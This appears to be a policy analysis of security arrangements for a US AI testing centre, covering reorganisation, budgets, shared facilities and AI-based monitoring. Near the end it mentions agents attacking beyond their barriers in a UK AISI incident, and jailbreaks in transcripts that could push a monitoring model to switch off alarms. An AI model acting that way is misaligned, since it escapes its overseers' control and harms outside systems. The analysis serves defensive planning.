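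The White House's AI task force may still change who tests what. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber security, biological risks, and the control of AI models. But it is a policy group with no laboratory, so CAISSI can't borrow a secure room or overnight guards from it.

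### Moving CAISSI out of NIST

CAISI could also improve its security by moving to a better-protected parent organisation. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of whether to move the centre to another Commerce Department office or make it a separate agency within the department, and whether it needs more powers and money. The draft Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within Commerce, and have it license and oversee the organisations that audit AI models.

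Neither move would improve security much. The centre would still depend on the Commerce Department, whose defences have failed in several simulated attacks, and it might lose the help of NIST, which has kept better track of its equipment than the rest of the department. A separate agency would also have to pay more of its own fixed costs.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from Commerce to the Energy, War or State department, according to Transformer's sources, because they worry that Commerce's purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with testing for safety. Energy looks best for security because its weapons laboratories already have both classified computing and scientists who understand dangerous materials. The War Department would offer similar protection, but companies and foreign partners might see the centre as part of the military and share less with it.

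Any move would disrupt work for months because the centre would need new accounts, new vetting arrangements and possibly new agreements with the companies. Transformer expects no move soon. The bill that orders the study would also limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

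### A closer tie to the White House

Two former government officials told ABC News that CAISSI's officials began reporting informally to a White House office in autumn 2026 without leaving NIST. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement.

Supporters of the arrangement hope it will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, since Transformer found that CAISSI was only marginally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its staff seem to have tested one of the restricted Anthropic models days before it went offline, but the decision depended mostly on who had influence with the president.

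Critics fear that officials will alter or play down findings to please the AI industry. The evidence supports this fear more strongly than the hope of more money. The administration had already removed a director and stopped the centre's reports, and the budget had not grown by November.

An informal reporting line could also weaken security. Under a formal arrangement, someone can list the officials allowed to see a company's documents and withdraw that access later. If staff brief the White House by phone call and forwarded email, copies may reach people neither the centre nor the company has approved. CAISSI could limit this by sending only its conclusions and keeping the transcripts and jailbreaks on its own systems.

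### Sharing facilities with other institutes

Institutes in different countries could share the cost of a night watch. If CAISSI and UK AISI divided the cost of a $3.6 million watch in proportion to their budgets, CAISSI would pay about $380,000 a year. Institutes could also avoid night shifts by dividing the watch across time zones. In winter, shifts from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time in London, San Francisco and Singapore, which also has a testing institute, would cover all 24 hours from Monday to Friday, but not weekends.

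No institutes are known to share a watch like this. CAISI and UK AISI have agreed to share research and model testing, according to Transformer, and in 2025 both tested the same Anthropic and OpenAI products. This avoids some duplicated work, but it doesn't let either institute use the other's guards or secure rooms.

Institutes that share a facility should keep a single copy of a sensitive document there, rather than one at each institute. If three institutes each have a 6% chance a year of leaking a document, and the risks are independent, giving all three a copy raises the yearly chance of a leak to about 17%. A single copy in a shared facility would keep it near 6%, as long as the facility is at least as secure as the institutes.

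Politics is a bigger obstacle to shared security monitoring than cost. The White House reportedly wants American authorities to test new models before the British do, and CAISI hires only US citizens. A shared monitoring team that sees alarms and connection records, but no transcripts or company documents, would be easier to agree on. Even those records would reveal when each institute was running a large test.

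A simpler, domestic option would be for CAISSI to book another agency's secure room for a few weeks a year. It would not have to build its own, but its tests would have to fit around that agency's work.

### Ring-fencing money for security

An institute's managers will be tempted to spend security money on testing, particularly if their funders judge them by how many reports they produce. Congress could prevent this by setting a minimum in the spending law for the centre's own security, as it already does for NIST's AI work as a whole.

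Reserving a fixed sum for security would work better than reserving a percentage of the budget, because a small institute's security costs don't shrink in line with its budget. If the law reserved 8%, the share of Anthropic's staff who worked in security-related areas in 2024, CAISSI would have $800,000 for security from its current $10 million. That would be just enough for the contracted watch and one security employee, which together cost about $710,000 by the earlier estimate. The $27 million in the president's request would provide about $2.2 million, which would pay for an in-house watch only at the lowest estimate.

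Ring-fencing $800,000 of the current budget for security would mean about two fewer testing posts, but it would protect against the kind of lapse that nearly halted NIST's vulnerability database. CAISSI's published budget sets no minimum for security spending, and its 2027 request doesn't include one.

A rigid rule could also cause waste, since officials might buy unnecessary software to use up the money before the year ends. Congress could reduce this risk by letting unspent money carry over and by requiring a simulated attack every year to test whether the spending had worked.

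### AI tools for monitoring and patching

AI tools could do some of the work of the security staff that a small institute can't hire. The evidence is strongest for using them to find security flaws. Microsoft's AI agents raised few false alarms when they examined its cloud services, though their record doesn't show how many flaws they missed.

An institute could also test its network by having an AI model attack it every week. In UK AISI's December results, a model broke into a well-defended practice network for a median of $168. At that price, weekly attacks would cost about $8,700 a year in model fees. An attack like this might have exposed the missing detection software at the Bureau of Industry and Security years earlier. The institute would need the developer's permission to use a model without safeguards, and strict barriers to keep it from attacking anyone else, as agents did in UK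 AISI's July incident. It would also need people to fix whatever the model found.

Checking repairs is easier to automate. Even without advanced AI, a program that repeated the original attack after each repair would probably have caught the Commerce Department's five failed website fixes.

There is much less evidence for using AI to watch for intrusions when staff are away. METR already uses automated monitoring, though most of it appears to be ordinary software. Its systems collect activity records, look for signs of stolen accounts, prompt staff to confirm new logins, and escalate alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took less than half that time. METR may respond to serious alerts much sooner, but a small institute that copied only the 12-hour rule could lose all its sensitive tests before anyone looked at an alert.

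False alarms are a particular problem in a laboratory where AI agents practise hacking. If a tool checks 10,000 events a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff have ten false alarms to investigate, which takes five hours at half an hour each. At a 1% error rate, it would take 50 hours a day, more than six full-time staff could handle.

If CAISSI used OpenAI's model to monitor its systems, that model might read Anthropic's confidential documents. An open model running on the institute's own machines would avoid this, but it might be less capable. Any model that reads test transcripts will also come across jailbreaks, which are designed to make models misbehave, so it shouldn't be able to open accounts or switch off alarms.

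CAISSI may not have to pay for all of these tools. The June order directed CISA to expand AI-based defence services for federal agencies and, where appropriate, to help those agencies get access to the most capable models. For now, the safest plan is to have software block suspicious logins immediately and wake an employee who can decide whether to stop a test.

### The cheapest adequate arrangement for each kind of access

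An arrangement is adequate here if stealing the secret from the institute is at least as hard as stealing it from the company or agency that shares it. No published test has measured any of these arrangements against that standard, so the last column shows which entries are existing practice and which are judgement.

| What the institute needs | Cheapest adequate arrangement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
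| Models that anyone can download | Ordinary department systems, with hacking tests on an isolated network | Judgement |
| An unreleased model with its normal safeguards | The company's interface, with phishing-resistant logins from approved devices only | Existing practice at METR |
| A model with safeguards removed | The same, plus close monitoring by the company and an institute employee on call | Judgement |
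| Private test questions and dangerous answers | Access for the project team only, early deletion where the law allows, and a contracted watch | Project-only access is existing practice at METR; the rest is judgement |
| Unpublished jailbreaks and attack tools | Isolated machines with very few users, and prompt reporting to the company | Judgement |
| Company documents about safeguards | Reading them on the company's premises and taking no copies | METR works on Anthropic's premises; the ban on copies is judgement |
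| Classified tests of hacking ability | The NSA's rooms, networks and cleared staff | Assigned partly to the NSA by the June order; the use of its rooms by CAISSI is judgement |
| Classified tests of biological or chemical risks | An Energy Department laboratory | Judgement |
| Tests that need secret weights | The company's own machines, with institute staff present | Judgement |
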